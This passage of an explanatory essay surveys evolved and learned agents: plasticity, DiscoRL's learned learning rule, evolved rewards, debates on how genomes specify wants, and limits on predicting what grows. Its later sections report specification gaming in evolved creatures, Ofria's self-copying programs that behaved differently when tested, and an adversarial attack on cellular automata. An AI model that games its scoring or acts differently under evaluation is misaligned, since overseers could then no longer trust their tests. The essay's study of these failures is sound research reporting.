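Plasticity could hardly help a badly wired network, but it could improve a fairly good one considerably, though only with the right setting. Networks that scored 350 to 450 gained an average of 60.6 points when the setting was chosen for each network, but only about 8 when they all shared one. The worst settings, Hebbian with no decay, lowered the scores of competent networks by 85 to 120 points. Anti-Hebbian settings generally worked better for networks scoring between 200 and 475, probably because they stop weights from growing out of control.

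Choosing the best of 75 settings exaggerates the gains, since some settings will look good by luck. But when Medvid and colleagues chose the settings using half the test episodes and scored them on the other half, 74% to 92% of the advantage remained.

Random networks seemed less sensitive to their settings. In the group scoring 350 to 450, sharing a single setting lost them only 40% of the gain, and in the next group only 14%. But those groups contained 18 and four random networks, so the comparison is weak.

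Some of the benefit came from real adaptation. In one test, gravity doubled without warning 200 steps into the attempt. In another, the pole suddenly became ten times heavier. Networks whose plasticity was off until the change still got about two-thirds of the benefit of having it on throughout.

Evolving η and λ along with the growth rules could give each network its own setting, but it never improved the final score. On CartPole, 21 of 30 evolutionary runs ended with an anti-Hebbian rule, as the earlier tests would suggest. The task was too easy to show a benefit, because evolution found perfect controllers within two generations with or without plasticity. On Acrobot, the task of swinging up a two-jointed arm, evolution did no better with plasticity than without it. When part of the arm became heavier midway, evolution with plasticity did slightly worse and took longer to reach a good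 score.

Evolution had found wirings that could cope with the heavier arm without learning. Medvid and colleagues relate this to earlier work by Lange and Sprekeler, who showed that innate behaviour can beat learning when an agent's life is too short for it to discover and use a better strategy. 200 generations may also have been too few for evolution to make good use of plasticity.

### DiscoRL

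These learning rules change weights using only the activity of nearby neurons and, in some cases, a reward. Most modern agents use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm calculates how to change the whole network to earn more reward. People usually write these algorithms as equations, but in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) trained one, called Learned Policy Gradient. After training only on toy problems, it could teach new agents to play Atari games with some success.

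DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, is a much larger version of the idea. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a learning rule that is itself a neural network, and the process has four steps:

1. An agent plays a game. It outputs the probability of each action, along with predictions, some of which have no assigned meaning.
2. The rule reads the agent's recent actions, rewards and outputs, and calculates what the outputs should have been.
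3. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets.
4. After some learning, the outer loop measures how well the agent plays and adjusts the rule so that future agents will learn better.

The outer loop adjusts the rule using gradients calculated through the agents' own updates, instead of mutations. Hundreds of agents train in parallel with the same rule, each in its own environment. The rule starts out random and gradually gives the extra predictions a use. Some came to indicate upcoming large rewards, and others how varied the agent's future choices would be.

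The first version, Disco57, trained on 57 Atari games. It scored 13.86 on them, better than earlier human-designed rules, according to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). This score is the average for the middle half of the games, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. The agents in this test learned from scratch, but the rule had already trained on the same games.

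Transfer to new games is better evidence of a general rule. Disco57 also worked in ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of environments it had not trained on. Oh and colleagues then added these to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The rules matched or beat the best existing methods on a number of tests. Performance improved as the number and variety of training environments increased.

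Disco103 has 754,778 parameters, according to *disco-103*, Asystemoffields's conversion of it for other software. That is more than 12 times the size of the walker's genome. But the same rule can train any number of agents, including ones much larger than those it was trained with, so it doesn't have to grow with the agent's network.

The parameter count also overstates the rule's description length. DeepMind made every part of the training deterministic, so in principle anyone could regenerate all 754,778 parameters from the code, the environments and the random seeds. This would take a lot of computation. Gaspard (2026) notes in *GREMLIN* that training Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores.

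A rule this general leaves the agent much more to learn. The walker's weights settled within 80 steps, because evolution had fitted its rules to one network and one task. During DiscoRL's training, each agent's lifetime was between 20 million and 200 million steps. DiscoRL's rule can't contain the layout of a particular game, so the agent has to learn the layout by playing.

### What people still designed

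People still designed much of DiscoRL's learning process. They chose the agents' networks, the information the rule receives, the kinds of output it can adjust, and the method that changes the weights. They also chose the environments, each with a reward.

In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) examined how these fixed parts interact with the learned rule. The agent represents its estimate of future reward with 601 categories on a compressed scale that people designed. The rule also has a memory that persists between updates. In Catch, a simple game about catching a falling ball, agents learned well with rewards scaled anywhere from 1,000 times smaller to 1,000 times larger. When Luo kept resetting the rule's memory, the agents could no longer handle the smaller rewards. The memory therefore helps the rule adjust to reward size, which the designed scale didn't do alone.

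In another test, a learned rule looked better than it was because of a storage limit that people had chosen. Luo reversed the controls in Catch partway through training, and Disco103, the learned rule, recovered much faster than DQN, an older algorithm that people wrote. Both methods store and reuse past experience, which became misleading after the reversal. When Luo gave DQN the same amount of storage as Disco103, DQN was slightly faster. When Luo also cleared the storage at the reversal, DQN's lead grew.

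A learned rule can sometimes become a short formula. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* trained a network to replace the part of a standard algorithm that discourages large changes in behaviour, then studied what the network did and wrote an equation based on it. The equation performed as well as the best methods on simulated movement tasks. That equation is far more compact than a network, but people had to find it, and the rest of the algorithm was already an equation.

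Automating this step is harder. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, found that automatic conversion into formulas worked poorly for rules with a memory or many inputs, and DiscoRL has both. They had more success asking a language model to propose algorithms as code. This usually takes tens of attempts, while an evolutionary search over formulas may need thousands. However, the model needed a good algorithm to start from. They used o3-mini, and newer, far more capable models may depend less on the starting algorithm.

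### Training a rule on random games

DiscoRL's training environments were games made by people, so the rule could have become specialised to such games. Gaspard tried replacing these games with ones made from random neural networks. In the new games, the state is a list of 32 numbers, and a random network determines how each of four actions changes it. Half the reward depends on whether the agent chooses the same action as a second random network, and the other half is a third random network's score for the resulting state.

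Most of the structure in these games is random, but Gaspard still designed the form of the reward and selected the games. A game qualified only if a version of DQN could learn to beat simple strategies such as repeating one action. Gaspard chose 16 of the first 48 that qualified and trained a rule on them for about 225 million steps, a tiny fraction of DiscoRL's training.

Gaspard then compared the trained rule with its untrained version on 26 games: the 16 training games, four other random games and six games made by people, including four Atari games. The trained rule did better on all 26. In a simulated moon landing, for example, agents averaged 47 points with the trained rule and −185 with the untrained one. Training on random games can therefore improve a rule's performance on games made by people.

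DQN still scored higher on every training game and all six human games, with 188 on the moon landing. The trained rule was also unreliable. In Space Invaders, three of its five agents came close to DQN's average of 297 points, but the other two scored only 19 and 34. Gaspard trained only one rule, so it is unclear how often the method would succeed or whether longer training would let it match DQN's scores.

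Disco103 did worse than DQN on four of the six human games in the same comparison, despite its much longer training. But these agents were small, saw the contents of the Atari console's memory instead of the screen, and learned for only 4 million steps, compared with the 200 million allowed in DiscoRL's published Atari results.

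## Can a genome specify what an agent will want?

DiscoRL's learning rule needs a reward, and people chose it in every game. A genome could specify the reward too and leave the behaviour to learning. The agent would then start life wanting something without knowing how to get it. "Wanting" here means only that the agent learns to do whatever brings the reward.

At least one evaluation of this kind has to be present from the start. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that an animal can't improve by learning unless it can tell good results from bad ones. If it had to learn to tell them apart, it would need another evaluation to guide that learning, and so on without end.

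### Rewards that evolved

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) let evolution determine how agents evaluated their situations. The agents lived in a simulated world with food and predators, and inherited the starting weights of two neural networks. The action network selected the agent's actions and changed with experience. The evaluation network rated the agent's situation and, according to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), stayed fixed for life and guided the action network's learning. An agent whose evaluation network rated being near predators highly would learn to approach them, and would probably die before reproducing.

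Populations that both evolved and learned did better than those that only evolved or only learned. Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* describes successful individuals that lived for 25,000 time steps. But evolution had an easy task because, as Batali and Grundy note, the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these two quantities determined which agents reproduced and which died.

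Batali and Grundy removed that help. Their worlds had 16 states, numbered in binary, and nothing marked which features mattered. In one world, each of the four actions flipped one digit. A state with two 1s was good for fitness, one with three or four was bad, and the rest were neutral. In some of the worlds, agents evolved evaluations accurate enough to make learning worthwhile. The evaluations also misrepresented the worlds systematically, often in ways that improved the agents' behaviour.

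An incomplete reward can make learning work against evolution. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that decided when to mate. Agents rewarded only for energy learned to lose interest in mating. Adding a built-in reward for the act of mating solved the problem.

### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

It might seem that the ideal innate reward is fitness itself. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best reward for a given learner as

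*r*\* = the reward *r* that maximises the average of *F*(*h*).

Here *h* is the history of one lifetime spent learning from *r*, *F* is the fitness of that lifetime, and the average is over all the environments the agent might be born into. Fitness is one of the candidates for *r*, so the best reward does at least as well as fitness, and the experiments showed that it can do far better.

The clearest example comes from a follow-up paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010). A simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid made of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can't see it until it gets there. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

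The bird plans its moves with a model of the world that it builds from experience, but the model takes no account of where the bird has been recently. If the only reward is for eating, the model goes on predicting food where the bird ate before, and the bird gets stuck. The best reward the researchers found was

*r* = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/*c*),

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating something it did two steps ago earns 0.49, and repeating something it did 20 steps ago earns 0.94. Eating adds only 0.147.

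| Reward | Worms eaten in a lifetime (average) |
|---|---|
| Eating only (fitness) | 1.09 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

Anyone who read this reward without knowing about the worms would conclude that the bird mainly wants variety. This preference makes up for a defect in the bird's model, and a bird that remembered which corridors it had just checked would need the preference much less. Singh and colleagues cite a related argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best if it cared only about its number of descendants, but one with an imperfect understanding does better if it also values steps along the way, such as eating and sex.

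In the 2009 experiments, the best reward made agents value something that added nothing to fitness directly. Food and water were in two corners of a 6 × 6 grid, and the corners changed from one lifetime to the next. Only the steps when the agent was not hungry counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Out of 3,240 rewards, this was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
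| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 per step if it is also thirsty. All the rewards that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but the size of the penalty had to be about right. If it was too large, the agents avoided thirst but didn't eat enough.

This experiment also shows what a genome can specify and what it can leave to learning. Water was useful in every lifetime, so the reward could include it, but its location varied, so each agent had to learn where it was. The agent could be in 144 situations (36 squares, hungry or not, thirsty or not), and four inherited numbers led it to learn what to do in those that mattered. It learned little about squares away from the route between food and water.

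Such a search can even produce play. In a third world, food was inside boxes that the agent had to open, but the boxes were empty for the first half of its life. The best reward made hunger slightly less unpleasant whenever a box was half open. The agents therefore practised opening boxes while they were empty, and were ready when the food appeared.

Singh and colleagues found these rewards by trying thousands of candidates, not by simulating evolution. The result of any such search depends on the environments it includes. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search over combinations of four general-purpose drives. The resulting reward helped agents learn the tasks used in the search and one new task. But when the agents had a reset action, which the search had not included, their learning collapsed and they did worse than agents with only the task's own reward.

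### Turner's argument

The rewards in these experiments depend on quantities that the programmer can find, such as a hunger flag or a step counter. People also seem to want things that no sense organ reports, such as status or the safety of their families. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the genome can't specify wants like these directly. The argument runs roughly as follows:

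1. People learn concepts such as death, family and status. A newborn brain doesn't yet contain them.
2. Which neurons will come to represent a concept depends on how learning goes, so their location isn't predictable in advance.
3. The genome was fixed before any of this learning took place. It therefore can't specify a circuit that connects to the neurons for "death", and a circuit that searched the finished brain for them would be far too complicated.
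4. The genome can specify circuits that connect to the sense organs, because those cells are in predictable places. A circuit fed by the retina could, for example, respond to cute faces and produce reward.
5. The genome must therefore shape wants about death or status indirectly, through fairly simple circuits, rewards and the general settings of the brain's learning.

Turner based the third step on a comparison with artificial networks. Someone who wants an AI to value trees can't write a program, before training, that will later find the AI's concept of a tree among its weights.

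The second step is the most open to question, because concepts might form in roughly the same relative positions in everyone, as regions for simple visual features do. Turner replied that people born blind develop different functional brain areas, so their concept of a person should be in a very different position from a sighted person's. If caring about others depended on a circuit wired to the usual position, people born blind would lack that care. Turner concluded that such a circuit either doesn't exist or doesn't matter much.

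Evidence suggests that the brains of blind people are less different than this implies. In 2020 Ratan Murty, Kanwisher and colleagues reported that when people born blind touched models of faces, a region responded in about the same place as the face region of sighted people. Turner's argument can still hold, because a region contains a vast number of neurons, and a genome that specifies roughly where faces are processed doesn't thereby specify which cells will represent a friend or a rival. But the argument is safer as a claim about individual neurons than as a claim about brain areas.

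Turner didn't regard the argument as a proof. He first gave a 4% chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

### Older signals from the body

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected that the argument starts too late in evolution. Organisms without neurons already find food, avoid danger and regulate their bodies. By the time evolution produced a cortex, animals had elaborate control systems for hunger, fear and mating. Kulveit thinks the genome connected the new learning areas to these systems through interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. The cortex learns to predict interoceptive signals, so its concepts become linked to those signals as the concepts form. Seeing a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, for instance, activates the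 older chemical systems for fear.

Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older systems, but asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts, which is still a fair request. Kulveit's account doesn't refute the third step either, because the genome specifies a connection to the fear system, which is in a predictable place, and not to the neurons for "weapon". But it does weaken the conclusion that the genome has only simple circuits to work with. A signal such as "short of energy" already summarises much information about the body, so a reward based on it can be much better targeted than one based on raw sensations.

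### A crude detector that trains a better one

Another reply in the same discussion was that the genome doesn't have to locate a learned concept if it can influence which concept forms. It could specify a crude detector that is right most of the time early in life. A learning circuit would use the detector's output as a teaching signal, learn which other cues accompany it, and eventually recognise the target much better than the detector can.

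In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman built a computer model of this process, described in an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. The model's starting program contains no description of a hand or a gaze, but it can detect a simple cue, one thing making another move. The thing causing the movement is usually a hand, so the cue supplies labelled examples from which the model learns to recognise hands. It then uses the assumption that people tend to look at hands to learn which way a face is looking.

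Turner answered that someone has to say what the crude detector is in each case. For hands it is movement, but it's hard to think of a simple signal that reliably picks out "this person is cheating me". Supporters of the idea have suggested cues for jealousy and empathy, such as tone of voice, laughter and pupil size. These are guesses, and few have been tested as thoroughly as imprinting.

### Imprinting

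Chicks and goslings learn whom to follow soon after they hatch. Normally they follow their mother and soon recognise her individually, but they can learn the wrong target. Goslings followed Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, and people have raised birds that follow a small aircraft.

In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues in Cambridge showed that chicks have both a built-in preference and a separate ability to learn to prefer a particular object. They trained some chicks with a rotating red box and others with a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken. Damage to a small region on both sides of the forebrain severely impaired the preference for a familiar box, but had much less effect on chicks trained with the fowl. Chicks raised in the dark, which had never seen either object, also came to prefer the fowl.

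The built-in preference is crude. Chicks responded to a head and neck, and a jumbled-up fowl attracted them as much as an intact one if its head and neck were in order. They didn't prefer the fowl to a stuffed duck, or even to a stuffed polecat, a predator.

The description "something with a head and neck" is much shorter than a description of a particular hen. It is enough because the first such animal a chick sees is nearly always its mother, and the chick then learns what she looks like. Imprinting is therefore good evidence that a crude detector can direct learning to the right target. But Turner pointed out that imprinting depends on direct sensory signals, so it doesn't solve the problem he raised. These experiments don't show that the same method could make an agent want something abstract, such as fairness.

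### Lehrman's objection to "innate"

The preference for the fowl also depended on experience, but that experience did not have to involve fowls. Chicks raised in the dark developed the preference if they had spent some time running in a wheel, but not if they had stayed undisturbed in the dark. This makes it hard to say whether such a preference is innate.

The psychologist Daniel Lehrman raised this difficulty in a 1953 attack on Lorenz's theory of instinct. Lorenz regarded a chick's pecking as innate because newly hatched chicks do it without practice. Lehrman cited work by Zing-Yang Kuo, who had watched embryos through openings in the egg. At first the heartbeat moves the embryo's head. Later the embryo nods by itself, opens and closes its beak, and swallows fluid. Kuo thought pecking developed out of these movements. Lehrman complained that calling the behaviour innate "adds nothing to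 an understanding of the developmental process" and tempts people to stop investigating. This criticism was one of Turner's reasons for lowering his estimate to 3%, since a want that looks built in may have developed in a similar way.

The word "innate" is fairly easy to apply to artificial agents, because an innate reward is a set of numbers in a file, and anyone can check that it was there before the agent learned anything. For animals, it is safest to use the word only for something that develops reliably without experience of its object. The chicks' liking for heads and necks is innate in this sense, even though it needs some activity to develop.

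### Byrnes's two subsystems

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised January 2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, turns these ideas into a theory that divides the whole brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, over 90% of the brain's volume, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at first and improve through learning. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains species-specific circuits that the genome specifies, including reflexes, drives and the rewards that train the learning subsystem. On this view, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status largely because their steering subsystems reward different things.

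The theory explains why mammals have two visual systems. When a mouse sees a dark shape expanding overhead, which often means that a bird is attacking, a circuit in its brainstem makes it run. The visual cortex might also learn to recognise such shapes, but the genome can't specify which of its neurons will do so, and a mouse can't safely learn about hawks by trial and error. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own simple visual system, which the superior colliculus in the brainstem provides. Byrnes thinks this duplication is good engineering and would include it in an artificial brain, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden cites it as an example of clumsy design by evolution.

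The hardest part is to explain how fixed circuits could respond to learned ideas. *Asterisk* gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed of a mistake made in front of an admired colleague. No steering circuit could represent "colleague". Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each works like this:

1. A steering circuit reacts to a crude trigger, such as a loud noise or a sign of danger.
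2. A predictor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem, and tries to anticipate that reaction.
3. Connections that improve the prediction grow stronger, and the others weaken.
4. Eventually a thought alone can activate the predictor, and the steering subsystem responds to the prediction.

The genome would have to specify only the steering circuit, the predictor and the rule for adjusting its connections. Learning would find the neurons that represent "colleague". Byrnes can therefore accept Turner's third step and still explain how learned ideas come to affect the steering subsystem.

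### The evidence from cell types

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) argue that the brain's cells fit this division. Recent atlases of the mouse brain sort its neurons into thousands of types by gene activity. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby deep regions have the most types. Different parts of the cortex have largely the same types, with modest variations.

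This is what one would expect if most of the genome's detail specified drives and reflexes, and the learning areas were built by repeating a few modules. Chen and Macosko suggest that the human cortex could grow so quickly in evolution because it mostly needed more copies of existing parts. They also cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itching, nausea or the effects of social isolation.

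The evidence is suggestive, but it isn't an independent test of Byrnes's theory, since Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the concept and helping with the writing. The variety of cells could also have other causes. The brainstem controls breathing and swallowing, which need specialised circuits whether or not it also teaches the cortex. A count of cell types doesn't show how many of them produce rewards or whether Thought Assessors exist.

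There is better evidence that brains have many separate teaching signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, and each kind signals to a different part of the fly's main learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches their tutor's song, so part of the reward depends on what the bird has learned. *Asterisk* is sympathetic to Byrnes but calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

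Neuroscientists also disagree about how much of the brain starts out unformed. The idea that the cortex is a fairly uniform learning machine is popular, but Zador argues that animals are born with highly structured wiring and that most of their behaviour doesn't come from clever learning. The face region in people born blind suggests that the genome has some influence over which parts of the cortex learn what. Byrnes allows for an innate large-scale layout, so neither point refutes him, but both make it less certain that nearly all of an adult's detailed wants and abilities come from a small set of steering circuits plus learning.

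### Likely wants

A short specification can make some wants likely without describing them. A chick's genome contains no description of its mother, yet nearly every chick raised by a hen comes to want to be near her. This want comes from a crude preference, a way of learning, and the usual presence of a hen when chicks hatch. The hen's presence isn't in the genome, and changing that condition can produce a bird that wants to follow an aircraft.

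An agent's wants can also diverge from the reward that produced them. *Reward Function Design* explains that many learning agents judge their plans by learned estimates of reward, not by the reward itself. Training makes the estimates match the reward in familiar situations, but they can differ elsewhere. The reward may also stop matching fitness. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length. The plants they eat respond to temperature, so a warming climate shifts the plants' timing without shifting the migration.

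## Why are the results hard to predict and control, and what helps?

The caribou's genome still does what it always did, but the climate has changed. Designers of artificial agents can face the same problem, because an agent that keeps developing after selection ends may become a different agent in new surroundings. Earlier in the process, it may be impossible to tell from a genome what it will grow into, and selection may favour agents that score well without doing what the designer wanted.

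### Why no general method can predict what will grow

Some growth programs never finish, and no method can identify all of them. Turing proved this in 1936, in a result known as the halting problem. Suppose a checker could read any program and correctly report whether it ever stops. Someone could then write a program that contains its own text, using the same trick as von Neumann's self-copying machine, and passes that text to the checker. The program then does the opposite of what the checker reports, running forever if the report is "it stops" and stopping if the report is "it runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program.

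In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a genome will grow a robot that turns left at lights. For any program, the designer could write a genome with the instruction "run this program to the end, then build a robot that turns left at lights". The robot appears only if the program stops, so a method that answered the designer's question for every genome would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *More Really is Different* (2008) gives a simpler example. No general method can tell whether a program squares its input, although people can often settle the question for a particular program.

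These results apply only to decoders that can run any program. HyperNEAT's decoder always finishes because it does one calculation for each connection, and a rewriting system with a fixed number of steps always finishes too. Cellular automata are harder to analyse. *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata* (2010) describes a version of Rice's theorem that Jarkko Kari proved for automata with infinitely many cells. It concerns the patterns that can still occur however long the automaton has run. When the cells form a single row, one can still always work out whether every pattern has a possible predecessor, but on a two-dimensional grid no method does this for every rule.

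Real experiments run on finite computers. A Game of Life on a 10 × 10 board has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns, so it must repeat one within that many steps and then cycle. Running it for long enough would therefore answer any question about its future. That could take far longer than the age of the universe, but most experimenters avoid the problem by setting a time limit. Bongard and Pfeifer, for example, stopped growth after 300 steps. If a run takes a few seconds, experimenters can simply grow the genome and see the result, without having to predict it.

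Testing what the finished agent will do is harder, because it may meet a huge number of situations. A computer can fully test a multiplexer, a circuit that uses some inputs to select which of several signals to pass on. With eight signals and three selecting inputs, there are only 2¹¹ = 2,048 input combinations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Babak Hodjat's system evolved a multiplexer with apparently too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected a fault and checked every case, but all were correct. The rules relied on the order in which the software evaluated them, so part of the solution was in the decoder.

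An agent that sees an 8 × 8 black-and-white picture has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years, and an agent with a memory can also respond differently to the same input depending on what it saw before. When the encoding has low locality, a small mutation can produce a very different agent, so results from one agent are also a poor guide to how its relatives behave.

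### What the score leaves out

Sims's famous virtual creatures of 1994 were block-shaped swimmers and walkers. He scored the walkers on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. At first, evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before measuring its movement.

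The swimmers found a fault in the simulated physics. A simulator moves objects in small time steps, and Sims's first version used a simple method, the Euler method, that treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. When the same method simulates a vibrating spring, it multiplies the spring's energy at every step by

1 + (ωΔ*t*)²,

where ω measures how fast the spring vibrates and Δ*t* is the length of the step. If ωΔ*t* is 0.01, the energy grows by about 1% in 100 steps. If the spring vibrates ten times as fast, the energy grows to 2.7 times its original value. Some swimmers gained impossible speed from errors like this by rapidly twitching small body parts. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together in a way that made the collision software throw them into the air. Both exploits disappeared once the faults had been corrected, and evolution then produced gaits that obeyed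 the laws of physics.

Fixing one loophole in the scoring can also open another. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most results were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that didn't move at all. Krcah then scored the creatures on how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures' scores increased nearly tenfold. These creatures had a heavy "head" on a long pole, and they kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air. The scores alone looked like a breakthrough, and Krcah discovered the trick only by watching the creatures.

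Charles Ofria's case is more troubling, because the agents behaved differently when tested. Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with frequent mutations, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system tested every mutant in isolation and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

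Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could spread faster. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors. The evolved Z80 programs that stopped early only during their test had relied on a similar difference between testing and normal running. The programs in both cases needed only some input that differed between the two situations, not a concept of a test.

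Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the stories can't be used to estimate how often exploits occur. But they show that a designer who fixes one exploit may have to find and fix several more. Training by reward can go wrong in the same way, as HalfCheetah's tumbling gaits show. If the genome specifies an innate reward, the designer controls behaviour even less directly.

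### Agents that develop after selection

An agent with a plasticity rule isn't finished when selection ends. Take the rule Δ*w* = η*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ − λ*w*, which Medvid and colleagues used in their grown networks. If the surroundings hold the two neurons' activities steady, the weight stops changing when

*w* = (η/λ)*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ.

Suppose η and λ are equal and the two neurons' activities in the selection environment are 0.8 and 0.5. The weight between them settles at 0.4. If new surroundings change the second activity to −0.5, the weight drifts to −0.4, and one neuron now inhibits the other instead of exciting it. The same genome then produces a different network from the one that was scored during selection.

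Selection may also fail to test whether networks learn. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the edible objects every generation so that no genome could store the answer. High-scoring networks evolved that had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever it had just been rewarded for. The original scores would not have revealed this weakness. Randomising the order fixed the experiment, because that strategy would then be right only half the time.

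Some changes that appear later in life are in the genome from the beginning. In *Creatures*, certain norn genes took effect only at puberty or in old age, so no test of a young norn could show what they did.

### A few altered cells

The cells in a neural cellular automaton keep updating their states in response to their neighbours, even after a pattern has formed. This allows a damaged lizard pattern to regrow its tail, but it also lets misleading signals spread.

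*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (2021) describes an attack on an automaton whose cells form the shape of a handwritten digit and exchange signals until they agree which digit it is. The researchers left the automaton's rule unchanged but replaced a random 10% of the cells with cells that followed a second rule, trained to make all the others answer "eight". Replacing 1% was often enough. Training the second rule took about a hundredth as many steps as training the original. Once the altered cells were gone, the remaining cells in most digits returned to the right answer.

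The lizard was much harder to change. With 10% of its cells altered, it sometimes lost its tail, sometimes kept a shorter one and sometimes became unstable. Altering 10% of the cells failed to turn it red. That took 60%, and the red pattern was unstable over long runs. The researchers suggest that the digit cells are easier to disrupt because they must be able to change their classification when a distant part of the digit changes, whereas the lizard's cells only ever have to grow a lizard. If this is right, flexible agents will tend to be more vulnerable, but two automata are too few to establish that. The altered cells had also been trained specifically to disrupt their neighbours, so random faults may not have the same effect.

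Ordinary neighbours can also disrupt growth. In *Identity Increases Stability of Neural Cellular Automata*, Stovold (2025) trained cells to grow a single gecko alone on the grid, then grew two geckos close together. Their outlines often broke down, and tumour-like growths began to form new geckos. Stovold also trained two versions with an extra number in each cell, called its identity. One version had to set this number to 1 in every living cell, and the other had to copy it from the first cell. In tests of 560 pairs for each version, the geckos without a trained identity gave much less consistent results at every distance except the largest, where the pairs hardly interacted.

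The repair that made the geckos grow more reliably also produced a behaviour that nobody had planned. When two geckos grew into the same space, one sometimes moved away, after about 175 steps in one example and 350 in another. Training had involved neither movement nor a second gecko. Moving away was more common in the version that copied its identity, even when both geckos had the same number.

### Restricting what can grow

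Limiting the encoding is the only method here that can rule something out in advance. If no genome can describe a body with more than four legs, the outer loop will never produce one. The guarantee is much weaker for behaviour, because different parts can often perform the same action. In another case that Lehman and colleagues collected, a robot arm learned to move a box around a table. The researchers then disabled its gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm only to push the box clumsily. But the search found ways to strike the box so that it forced the fingers apart and lodged between them, letting the arm carry it.

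Compressed genomes seemed to prevent HalfCheetah's exploits, but the evidence was weak. The loss of novelty from restricting a genome is easier to see. POET evolves obstacle courses along with the agents that cross them. It moves agents between courses, and some eventually solve courses that direct training can't. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues that POET must still reach a plateau once its agents can cross every kind of terrain its encoding can describe. Restricting the genome therefore excludes useful designs along with unwanted ones, and the designer may never find out which useful designs were excluded.

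### Selecting and testing in more conditions

Varying the conditions during selection is better supported. Randomising the order of food and poison removed the shortcut in Ellefsen's experiment, and Fehrman and colleagues' controllers coped with more ages than the three used in selection. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that agents trained on a wide and growing range of challenges generalise better to new tasks. But variation helps only with the conditions someone thinks to vary. It can also make learning harder to evolve, as it did for Heesom-Green and colleagues' agents, which did better if their ancestors had begun in an unchanging world.

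Selecting under varied conditions can rule out unusual designs such as Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit. Thompson evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip until it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only on that chip and at the laboratory's temperature. It also worked less well after Thompson switched off parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, apparently because they had been influencing it electromagnetically. Selecting on several chips at several temperatures would probably have produced a more dependable circuit, but it would also have eliminated this design, which no engineer would have thought of.

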